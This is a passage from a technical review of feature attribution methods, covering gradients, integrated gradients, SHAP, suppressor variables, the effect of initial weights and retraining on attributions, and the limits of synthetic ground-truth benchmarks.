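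The same holds for the first layer of a neural network. Each unit in that layer applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum wᵀx. By the chain rule, the derivative of the error with respect to w is, for each training case, a multiple of x, so training can again move the weights only along the data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) used this fact in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* to calculate the size of the leftover gradient. In their networks, only the first layer is trainable, and each unit outputs max(wᵀx, 0), so it is active only when its weighted sum is positive. The gradient of the network's output with respect to its input is then the sum of the active units' weights, each multiplied by a fixed output weight. In directions perpendicular to the data, the active units' weights still have their starting values, so the leftover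 gradient comes entirely from those values.

Let a be the share of units that are active at a given input, and q the share of dimensions in which the data do not vary. With the usual random starting weights, the length of the leftover gradient is, with high probability, between

√(aq/2) and √(2aq)

Melamed and colleagues ran one experiment on images of digits with 784 pixels, after reducing their variation to 32 dimensions. If half the units are active, the formula gives a length between 0.49 and 0.98, however long training lasts. The leftover is large enough to affect predictions as well as explanations. Melamed and colleagues proved that, under further conditions, a small change to the input in a direction away from the data can reverse the classification, and that the same direction works for every input. Training the later layers as well changes how the leftover weights add up but doesn't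 remove them.

Real data vary at least slightly in almost every direction. In CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance, so the other 2,856 share 5%. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adds that one cannot count the off-manifold dimensions of real data exactly, particularly when the manifold is curved. In practice, it therefore matters how fast training corrects the weights in directions that vary only slightly.

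*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) shows that, in a linear model, the difference between the current weights and the best ones is multiplied by I − ηΣ at every training step. After t steps, the error along an eigenvector of Σ with variance λₖ is therefore (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ times its original value.

In the example of 200 inputs, the shared direction has variance 190.05 and the other 199 have variance 0.05, so training is about 3,800 times slower along those 199. With a step size of 0.005, each step removes 95% of the remaining error along the shared direction but only 0.025% along the others. A larger step size would not help much, because training becomes unstable along the shared direction above 0.0105.

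Suppose a model has 200 inputs, the correct weights are all 0.005, and the starting weights are random with variance 1/200, a standard choice for that many inputs. After ten steps the model has learned the shared direction almost perfectly. Its squared error is 0.05 above the minimum, while the predictable part of the target has variance 0.95. Yet the typical weight is still about 0.07 in size, 14 times the correct value, and about 47% of the weights are negative. Two models that start from different random weights would make predictions that correlate at 0.95, but their gradients would be nearly perpendicular.

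Removing 99% of the starting error in the slow directions would take about 18,400 steps. The weights would then approach the least-squares weights for the sample, which had standard errors of 0.05 with 8,000 cases. Longer training would therefore replace random error from the starting weights with sampling error of similar size.

### Weight decay and adaptive optimizers

Weight decay, the most direct way to remove leftover starting values, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a ridge penalty. In directions perpendicular to the data, only the decay changes the weights, so Melamed and colleagues find that T steps multiply the leftover gradient by (1 − ηα)ᵀ, where η is the step size and α is the strength of the decay. This can be slow, since with η = 0.1 and α = 0.0005 the leftover gradient halves about every 14,000 steps.

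Smaller starting weights have a similar effect without the wait, since the leftover gradient is proportional to their size. Melamed and colleagues tested this in three-layer networks by dividing the first layer's starting weights by increasingly large factors. As the factor grew, larger changes were needed to alter a classification in directions in which the data don't vary, while the size of the change needed in directions in which they do vary barely changed.

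Neither method recovers the correct weights. In directions where the inputs don't vary, the data can't determine the weights, and both methods set them to roughly zero. In directions where the inputs vary slightly, weight decay also suppresses real signal, as ridge regression does.

Many networks are trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. This gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. It also means the steps are no longer weighted sums of training inputs, so training can change the weights in directions where the data do not vary.

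In the time-series example with k = 0.5, the error's derivative for the second weight is always half that for the first. An adaptive optimizer divides each derivative by its own size, so it moves both weights by equal steps. Starting from (0, 0), it ends near (0.33, 0.33), while gradient descent ends at (0.4, 0.2). Both pairs of weights fit the data exactly, so the choice of optimizer determines whether x₁ appears twice as important as x₂ or equally important.

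Ma and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers. Natural images have little variance at high spatial frequencies, which are rapid alternations between neighbouring pixels, and removing more than half of all frequency components from the training images hardly affected accuracy on normal test images. The researchers then trained networks on seven datasets with Adam, RMSProp and ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Accuracy was similar for all three optimizers, and low-frequency noise harmed all the networks about equally. High-frequency noise hardly affected the networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, but on some datasets it greatly reduced the accuracy of those trained with Adam and RMSProp. This evidence about gradients is indirect, because Ma and colleagues measured accuracy under noise and not attributions, but it suggests that the choice of optimizer affects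 how strongly a network responds to input directions that are not needed for accurate prediction.

### Robust models have less arbitrary gradients

Unrealistic inputs drastically change the outputs of the models in these proofs. In the disguised loan model, an error of 0.01 in an applicant's taxes changes the weighted sum by 10, and so changes the odds of a loan by a factor of about 22,000. Requiring a model to be stable under such errors removes much of the freedom to change its gradients without changing its predictions much.

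Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made this precise. Suppose one adds a little random noise of variance σ² to every input. The output then changes by approximately the gradient times the noise, so its average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖², where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. If the noise only points off the manifold, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. Dividing one by the other gives

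‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

For very small noise, the off-manifold share of a model's sensitivity therefore equals the share of its squared gradient that points off the manifold. A model unaffected by off-manifold noise must have a gradient that lies along the manifold. The off-manifold share is 0.2% for the original loan model with taxes as an unused third input, and over 99.999% for the disguised model.

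Srinivas and colleagues also argue that training for robustness removes mainly the off-manifold part of the gradient. A common method penalizes the gradient's squared length. A network can reduce the off-manifold part without losing accuracy, but reducing the gradient along the data lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As they strengthened the penalty, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while sensitivity along the manifold at first stayed about the same. With very strong penalties, both fell, and so did accuracy. The gradients looked most like meaningful changes to the image at intermediate strengths, as judged by their similarity to the gradients of a separate image-generating model.

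So gradients need not be arbitrary, but whether they are depends on how the network is trained. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with little or no penalty were more sensitive off the manifold than along it, which is consistent with traces of the initial weights remaining after training. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks.

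The best possible classifier provably has gradients along the part of the data that carries information about the class. But that classifier is undefined off the manifold, where no class has any data. Adding noise to the data defines it there, so the noise helps determine the gradient. In linear models, training with noise is equivalent to ridge regression, so it shares weight among correlated inputs in the same way. In the time-series example, slight, equal noise in both inputs gives weights close to (0.4, 0.2), whether the target was generated as x₂ or as 0.5 x₁. Projecting the gradient of any of the perfect models onto the line gives the same pair. These weights are stable and reproducible, but they cannot be used to tell which input the target depends on.

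### When a change in one input is the question

A gradient can also be exactly what the user needs, and then integrated gradients and SHAP may be worse. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one input changes within some range and the others stay fixed. It studies attribution methods that, like integrated gradients and SHAP, have two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction at the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

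For any behaviour within the range and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. The score depends partly on what the model does outside the range, near the baseline, and one can adjust the model there without changing its behaviour within the range. So no rule based on the score can reliably tell two kinds of behaviour apart. In the worst case, such a rule is no better than guessing, because its rate of correct detections is no higher than its rate of false alarms. The proof requires only that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

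This failure can occur with a single input, so it does not depend on correlations. The function f(x) = 4x(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls. At x = 0.75, integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give a score of 0.75, although raising x would lower the output. The slope there is −2, which has the right sign. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

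When the change to one input is small enough, the gradient provably and perfectly distinguishes models that respond noticeably from models that respond at most half as much. This follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative. How small the change must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at one point and rise steeply right next to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether methods such as SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients could predict if raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tables, but were also close to guessing on images. For changes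 of this size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too steeply.

These results are consistent with those of Anders and colleagues. The tests hold the other inputs fixed, so for correlated inputs the tests measure how the model behaves off the manifold. The gradient describes that behaviour correctly, even in a disguised model. This behaviour matters when one input really can change alone, as when the thermometer breaks or a clerk mistypes a number. A bank can use the weight of −1,000 to work out how its disguised model would respond to a wrong tax record.

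The weight of 400.1 is misleading for an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help. If her income rises by 0.1 on the model's scale, that weight alone adds about 40 to the weighted sum. But her taxes also rise by 0.04, which cancels almost all of that, so the sum increases by only 0.01.

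## Simulations in which the correct attribution is known

We can easily see that the weight of 400.1 misleads the loan applicant because Anders and colleagues wrote the bank's formula themselves and fixed the relation between income and taxes. With real data, nobody knows the right attribution. If a network trained on gene activity gives one gene a large score, we can't check that score against the gene's true contribution. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to the two usual substitutes for a known answer, which are expert judgment and deleting an input to see whether accuracy falls. Experts may reject a correct explanation if the model has found a real pattern that they don't know about. A fall in accuracy shows that the model needs the input, but not what role the input plays.

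Researchers generate artificial data from a formula so that they can derive the correct attribution from it, but they still have to define "correct". Some count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, while others judge its importance by the term it adds to the formula. The same input to the same model can be important under one definition and unimportant under the other.

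### An input that helps without carrying information

An input that is uninformative on its own can still improve a model's predictions. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women and is revealed by a physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A patient's sex alone doesn't help predict whether the patient is ill, but a model that knows it can subtract the normal level for that sex from the marker and so diagnose more accurately. Sex is then a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that a model uses to cancel noise in another input.

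Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a case with two inputs. The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are independent of z and normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Since x₂ consists only of noise, a model given x₂ alone can do no better than chance.

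Now let a model add b times x₂ to x₁. Its output is z + η₁ + bη₂, in which the noise has variance

Var(η₁ + bη₂) = s₁² + 2bc s₁s₂ + b²s₂²

The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to b is zero, that is, where 2c s₁s₂ + 2b s₂² = 0. This gives

b = −c s₁/s₂

The best model is therefore x₁ − (c s₁/s₂)x₂, or any positive multiple of it. The subtraction reduces the noise variance from s₁² to s₁²(1 − c²).

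In one of Wilming and colleagues' examples, s₁ = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, so b is 2.07 and the weight on the suppressor is about twice the weight on the only informative input. A model that predicts z from the sign of its output is wrong in 15.9% of cases if it uses x₁ alone and in 4.8% if it uses both inputs.

The factor of two depends on the units, however. Here x₂ varies little, so cancelling the noise in x₁ takes a large weight on x₂. Rescaling both inputs to variance 1 changes the ratio of the weights to |c|s₁/√(1 + s₁²), which is 0.57 in the example and always below 1. The suppressor then cannot outrank x₁ in this model, but its weight is still far from zero.

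This problem differs from those in the previous sections because the data identify the ratio of the weights unless the correlation is exactly ±1. More data would make the estimate of b more precise without bringing it closer to zero, and retrained models would give similar estimates. A clinician could still misread the estimate as evidence that sex affects the disease.

### Which methods credit the suppressor

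The output of the best model has no covariance with the suppressor:

Cov(x₂, x₁ − (c s₁/s₂)x₂) = c s₁s₂ − (c s₁/s₂)s₂² = 0

Across realistic cases, the output does not tend to rise or fall with x₂, because the direct effect of x₂ exactly offsets its association with x₁. Methods that relate the output to x₂ as both vary in the data give x₂ a score of zero, while methods that change x₂ and keep x₁ fixed show a strong effect. The following scores for x₂ assume a weight of 1 on x₁.

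| Method | Score for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −c s₁/s₂ |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline x′ | −(c s₁/s₂)(x₂ − x′₂) |
| Interventional SHAP | −(c s₁/s₂)x₂ |
| Conditional SHAP | −(c s₁/s₂)/2 times the part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict |
| Permutation importance | 2c²s₁² |
| Pattern, FIRM, marginal plots | 0 |

Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input among the cases and measures how much the squared error rises. In the example, shuffling x₂ raises the error rate to 21.7%, which is worse than leaving x₂ out, because the shuffled values add noise. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs around one case, roughly recovers the original weights and so also credits x₂.

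Conditional SHAP takes the correlation into account but still generally gives x₂ a nonzero score. Learning x₂ first does not change the expected output. Learning it after x₁ does, because x₂ helps to tell how much of x₁ is noise. The score is the average of the changes over the two orders.

The methods in the last row all use the correlations in the data. Pattern is the covariance of each input with the model's output. FIRM measures how much the expected output varies as one input varies and the others vary with it. A marginal plot shows the average output among cases with a given value of an input.

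Wilming and colleagues had found a similar divide in their benchmark of artificial 64-pixel images, which belonged to two classes. A class-dependent signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a random disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore carried no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate.

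The researchers then measured how often a method ranked a random pixel with signal above a random pixel without it. Random scores would do so half the time. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks came close to 100% at the highest signal strength, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 60%. SHAP did only moderately well, even in a version that accounted for correlations. Permutation importance scored the upper right corner much higher than the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed.

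Pattern's success follows almost directly from how the benchmark defines importance. A pixel counts as important if it is associated with the class, and Pattern estimates how each pixel varies with a classifier's prediction of the class. That definition suits linear tasks but can fail on nonlinear ones. Suppose a target is the product of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Neither input alone is associated with the target, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in nonlinear tasks the information about the target may lie only in the dependencies between inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) has since adapted Pattern to nonlinear models by applying it to linear approximations around individual cases, which reduced the credit given to suppressors in the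 paper's tests.

### When crediting the suppressor is right

As with the broken thermometer, crediting x₂ is correct if the question is which inputs the model uses. If the instrument that measures x₂ breaks and always reads zero, the error rate in the example rises from 4.8% to 15.9%. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing an input's influence on the output can help when debugging a model. Sarpong and Commey regard interventional SHAP as the natural choice for debugging.

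Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by interventional and by conditional SHAP values, then set up to ten inputs to their averages, one at a time, in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, as expected, since the test changes inputs separately. The test did not measure whether an applicant who made those changes would be more likely to repay.

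Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. As with the unused thermometer, conditional SHAP gave some of the credit to an input the model never received, body mass index.

The same property helped when they wanted to find out what determined the target. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. When several genes were correlated, the lasso tended to pick a few of them, not always the right ones. Conditional SHAP gave some credit to the others, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking did.

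Haufe and colleagues argue that even an auditor who only wants to check a model needs to know why it uses an input. Their simplest example is x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of the target y. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly. Both weights are 1, yet the output is independent of x₂ because adding x₂ cancels the −x₂ in x₁. If x₂ were the sex of job applicants, the predictions of a model that used only x₁ would depend on sex, and adding x₂ with a weight of 1 would remove that dependence.

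This is a strong objection to treating a large weight on a protected attribute as proof of discrimination. The weight still correctly describes what happens if a clerk enters the wrong sex, because x₁ then stays the same.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Linear examples prove that suppressors can receive credit, but they don't show how much suppressors matter in image classifiers. To investigate this, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell the animals apart. In another, half of each group had it, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor. The third version had no watermarks.

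The networks in the first group learned to rely on the watermark. On new photographs with the same imbalance, they ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common in dog and cat photographs. If attributions mainly reflected what a network had learned, the watermarked area should have scored much higher for these networks than for the others.

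Instead, five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark for all three groups. Whether a test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance the methods assigned to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

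Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution methods assign importance to visually prominent structures whether or not they carry information. Some of that importance may still correctly describe the networks, because a network can respond to a watermark even if it saw none in training. The networks trained without watermarks ranked dogs above cats 90% of the time on clean photographs but 87% of the time when half of the photographs had watermarks. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a network learned to associate watermarks with dogs.

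### Ocean temperatures and 360 networks

Suppressors receive credit even when the data identify the best model. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, studied what happens when strong correlations allow many different networks to predict well. They built on a type of test that Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes had introduced in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021). The inputs are artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the usual temperature. Each map has 460 ocean cells, and the target is

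F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₆₀(x₄₆₀)

Each Cᵢ is a different random function made of straight segments, so the target depends nonlinearly on every cell. The target is the sum of one such term per cell, so the correct attribution for cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

This definition contradicts the one in the suppressor benchmark. The model x₁ + 2.07x₂ is also additive, so Krell and colleagues' definition would give the suppressor a contribution of 2.07x₂, whereas Wilming and colleagues' definition requires zero. Krell and colleagues measure whether an attribution recovers the terms of a formula, so their results don't show whether each cell is associated with the target.

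To make the maps realistic, the researchers estimated the correlations between cells from monthly observations and drew random maps with those correlations. They then strengthened the correlations in steps by mixing the correlation matrix with one in which every entry is 1, which produced nine levels of correlation. At each level they generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps and trained ten networks on each set, for a total of 360 networks. The ten networks had the same six hidden layers and differed only in their random starting weights.

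For each network, they calculated attributions for 100 maps it had not been trained on. They then correlated each attribution with the correct attribution across the 460 cells, with 1 meaning a perfect match in pattern. This gave 1,000 values for each combination of correlation level and sample size.

With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not reduce the average match. The average rose at first, and Krell and colleagues suspect this happened because similar values in neighbouring cells made the function easier to learn. But the spread of the matches also grew, with a sharp increase at the sixth level. At the highest levels, many attributions were closer to the truth than before, while others were worse than almost any at the lower levels. The average is therefore a poor guide to how accurate an attribution will be for a single network and a single map.

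Larger samples improved the average match between the attributions and the correct ones, and narrowed the spread. With a million maps, the match was close at every level of correlation. The results for gradient times input and SHAP were very similar.

This result offers only limited reassurance about real climate data. A thousand monthly maps correspond to 83 years of observations, but a million would take more than 83,000 years. The simulated targets were also the exact outputs of F, with no noise. In a linear model without noise, even severe collinearity causes no sampling error as long as it is not exact. A network trained on a million noisy targets could still divide credit wrongly among correlated inputs.

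### Why the plain gradient did so badly

The plain gradient matched the truth much less closely than gradient times input or SHAP did. Krell and colleagues included it only as a check, because the earlier benchmark had found practically no correlation between gradients and the true contributions. Gradients differ from contributions because they measure sensitivity. If a cell's term is C(x) = 2x, where x is the cell's departure from its normal temperature in degrees, the slope is always 2, but the contribution is 2 when the cell is one degree warmer than normal, −2 when it is one degree colder, and zero when the temperature is exactly normal.

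The gradient can therefore be accurate and still score low on this benchmark, which tests how much each input contributes to the output. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be suitable for estimating sensitivity instead. Multiplying the gradient by the input accounts for the input's sign and size, but the result only approximates the contribution when the slope varies. Suppose a term is zero at x = 0 and rises with slope 1 up to x = 1 and with slope 3 after that. At x = 2 the term contributes 1 + 3 = 4, but gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6.

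The main findings of Krell and colleagues thus concern gradient times input and SHAP, but they also have a consequence for plain gradients. When ten networks receive the same map, gradient times input multiplies each network's slope for a given cell by that cell's temperature, which is the same for all ten. If the products differ between networks, the slopes must differ too.

### Did the explanations fail, or did the networks differ?

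The spread may have widened because the attribution methods became worse at describing the networks, or because the networks had learned different functions and the methods described them correctly. To find out which, Krell and colleagues used tests of faithfulness, which compare an attribution with the network's behaviour rather than with F.

One test zeroed 50 random cells and measured how much the network's output changed, repeating this 30 times for each map. If an attribution is faithful, the output should change more when the altered cells' scores have a larger sum. Another test changed one cell at a time to each of five typical values and checked whether cells with larger scores caused larger changes in the output.

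Neither measure of faithfulness showed a general decline as the correlations grew stronger. Krell and colleagues infer that the methods still described the networks about as well, and that the networks had learned different functions with similar accuracy. This agrees with the algebra of linear models. At higher correlations, the attributions were also spread over more cells, which suggests that the networks used more of the map.

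Haufe and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests because a method can pass them while assigning importance to a suppressor. That is acceptable here because the tests only need to show whether the attributions describe the networks. Setting 50 scattered cells to zero produces unrealistic maps, but gradient times input and SHAP also describe how a network responds when some cells change and others do not. A more serious limitation is that the tests are approximate. A constant average score makes it unlikely that worse explanations caused most of the spread, but they could still have caused some of it.

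Krell and colleagues also found that the more closely the ten networks' attributions for a map agreed with one another, the more closely they tended to match the truth. They caution that this relationship needs testing on other datasets and architectures, but it suggests that disagreement between retrained networks is a good reason to doubt their attributions for real data, where F is unknown. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks with the same architecture and training method may share a bias. Ridge regression, for instance, reliably gives near-duplicate inputs similar weights even when their true weights have opposite signs. Much of the disagreement among the ten networks was between neighbouring cells, and summing the scores over small blocks of cells reduced it.

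### Correlation compared with interaction

In an additive function, the effect of one input never depends on another. Where it does, the inputs interact. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, compared the damage that interactions and correlations do to explanations, using two formulas with four inputs:

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄

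y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃x₄

They generated 1,000 cases from each formula, once with independent inputs and once with x₁ and x₂ perfectly correlated. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each dataset. They treated the Shapley values calculated from the formula itself as the correct attributions. Shapley values are averages over subsets of inputs, which SHAP approximates. They then averaged the explanations that LIME, SHAP and other methods gave for individual cases over the whole training set, and measured how far these averages were from the correct values.

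The explanations were most accurate for the first formula with independent inputs. Correlation made every method less accurate, but replacing the sum x₃ + x₄ with the product x₃x₄ reduced accuracy much more. With the product in the formula, a version of SHAP designed for correlated inputs was less accurate than ordinary SHAP. Smith and colleagues think this was partly because their ordinary SHAP used an algorithm made for trees. The importance measures normally used with random forests did best, even when the inputs were correlated and the formula contained the product.

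These results show that missed interactions can do more harm than correlation, but the comparison depends on the size of each. With independent inputs, the product accounts for 12/34, or 35%, of the output's variance if the stated spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are variances, and for 144/184, or 78%, if they are standard deviations. The correlation affected only one pair of inputs, both with positive weights, which is a much milder problem than having hundreds of correlated inputs whose estimated weights can easily change sign.

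The study also does not separate errors in the explanations from differences in what the forests learned. When x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated, the data cannot determine their separate weights, so an explanation that describes the forest correctly may score lower because it differs from the formula. Krell and colleagues' faithfulness tests address this problem, but Smith and colleagues ran no comparable test and did not test gradients or neural networks.

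For the product x₃x₄, the derivative with respect to x₃ is x₄, which averages to zero over the data even though x₃ matters in almost every case. Gradient times input assigns x₃x₄ to each of the two inputs, so their attributions sum to twice what the product adds to the output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign half of x₃x₄ to each input, which gives the correct sum.

### What additive functions cannot show

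Tests on additive functions cannot reveal this double counting, because no term depends on more than one input. Changing one input also changes an additive function by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP therefore give identical scores for the true formula if they use the same baseline, and the order in which SHAP reveals the inputs makes no difference. This makes the correct attribution easy to define, but it also means the benchmark cannot show which method works better when the effect of one input depends on the others.

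Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may depend on the additive form of F and on their choice of network. In their fully connected networks, each cell is a separate input to the first layer. Convolutional networks, which are common for images and maps, combine neighbouring cells from the start, so a single cell may mean little on its own. Haufe and colleagues note that artificial data can never cover every realistic situation. A benchmark can show that a method does not always work, but a good score does not establish that the method will work on other data.

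The gap matters most when inputs are both correlated and interacting, because an additive function can then closely imitate an interaction. Take two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99, and compare the models

f = x₁x₂ and g = (x₁² + x₂²)/2

The outputs of f and g differ by (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which averages only 0.01, while the output of f has a standard deviation of 1.41. At the point (1, 1), both models have the output 1 and the gradient (1, 1), and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attribute ½ to each input. But if x₂ drops to 0 while x₁ stays at 1, the output of f falls to 0 and that of g falls only to ½. A benchmark built from additive functions such as g contains no models like f, so it cannot test whether an explanation shows users that a model needs both inputs.

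## How far attributions change when a model is retrained

Real data come with no formula to check an attribution against, but researchers can usually retrain the model. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training cases. A number called the seed determines these choices. In a retraining study, researchers keep the data, architecture and training method the same, change only the seed, and compare the attributions of the resulting models. Krell and colleagues did this with ten networks per setting, and they also had the true contributions for comparison.

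If the retrained models predict equally well but have different attributions, the data and the training method together do not determine which inputs matter, and comparing the models cannot show which attributions are right. For example, one network may predict heating demand from the left thermometer and another from the right one, and training a thousand more networks would not show which thermometer matters.

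Agreement between the models is harder to interpret, because retraining with new seeds alone can miss the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. Least squares usually has only one solution for a given sample, so every run returns the same weights. This would happen even in the example of 200 inputs and 8,000 cases, where the standard errors were ten times the true weights. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found the same with XGBoost, a widely used program that predicts with a sequence of decision trees. When they switched off its random sampling of cases and inputs, 50 models with different seeds ranked the inputs identically. When they gave each model a different random 80% of the cases, the order of 45 pairs of inputs became unstable.

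### Random starts and image gradients

In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much the gradients of image classifiers depend on the seed. They trained 30 copies of a standard network, ResNet18, to sort photographs into ten classes, such as golf balls and parachutes. The networks were about equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, the researchers calculated every pixel's gradient in all 30 networks, and then its mean μ and standard deviation σ across the networks. They summarised the result as a signal-to-noise ratio:

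r = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the list of values for all pixels. The average ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the part they had in common. Across three architectures and two sets of photographs, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

This ratio also gives an estimate of how similar the gradients of two networks are likely to be. The expected dot product of two independent maps is ‖μ‖², and the expected squared length of each is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones, is therefore roughly r²/(1 + r²), or about 0.26 when r = 0.59.

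More elaborate methods also had low ratios, between 0.58 and 0.74 for integrated gradients and between 0.25 and 0.42 for SHAP, the lowest of all. Only GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the gradients of an internal layer, had ratios above 1. Woerl and colleagues point out that a low ratio does not make a method bad. If the networks really rely on different parts of an image, a method that describes each network precisely will show larger differences between them.

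Traces of the starting weights cause some of this noise, as the proofs about neural networks suggest, but not all of it. When all networks started with the same weights and differed only in the random choices made during training, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, still below 1. The increase may overstate the improvement, because any trace of the shared starting weights now counts as signal.

Woerl and colleagues varied the network architecture, using small pictures of clothes. Wider networks had higher ratios and deeper ones lower, but the largest drop came from adding nonlinear operations. All of these networks took the same correlated pixels as input, so correlation alone cannot explain why some had much noisier gradients than others. The study did not vary the correlation between pixels, so its results do not show how much of the noise correlation causes.

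### Why no ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues ask whether a better attribution method could produce a ranking that survives retraining. Let φⱼ(f) be the overall importance that some method assigns to input j in model f. They define three properties that one might want from a ranking of the inputs:

- It is faithful to a model f if it places input j above input k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
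- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it has no ties.

One theorem applies when two models rank a pair of correlated inputs in opposite orders, with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) in one model and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′) in the other. In that case, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models.

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs, j or k, first. If it places j first, stability requires j to come first for f′ too, but faithfulness to f′ requires k to come first. If it places k first, the same contradiction arises with f. For the thermometers, f could be 20 − x₁ and f′ could be 20 − x₂.

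The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, since two models that disagree cannot both match one fixed order. Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple and compare it with Arrow's theorem on voting. They also used Lean, a proof-checking program, to confirm that the proof needs no assumption beyond the disagreement itself. The harder question is whether models disagree within the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same task.

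Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument. If swapping inputs j and k would leave the data distribution unchanged, and the training method favours neither input, then training is equally likely to give either one the larger attribution. If exact ties never occur, each order has a probability of ½.

This probability is for retraining on a new sample of data with a new seed. Within one sample, chance usually makes one of the two inputs slightly more useful, so retraining on that sample may favour the same input every time. The argument also does not require the inputs to be correlated. Chance would also decide the order of two independent inputs with exactly equal effects, because they would be just as interchangeable.

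### What correlation adds

Correlation matters more when the inputs are not equally important. If the difference φⱼ − φₖ has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across retrained models, and is roughly normally distributed, the less important input comes out ahead with probability

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal inputs have Δ = 0 and a probability of ½ whatever their correlation. For unequal inputs, correlation can increase σ or reduce Δ, so that chance decides the order of inputs whose true effects clearly differ.

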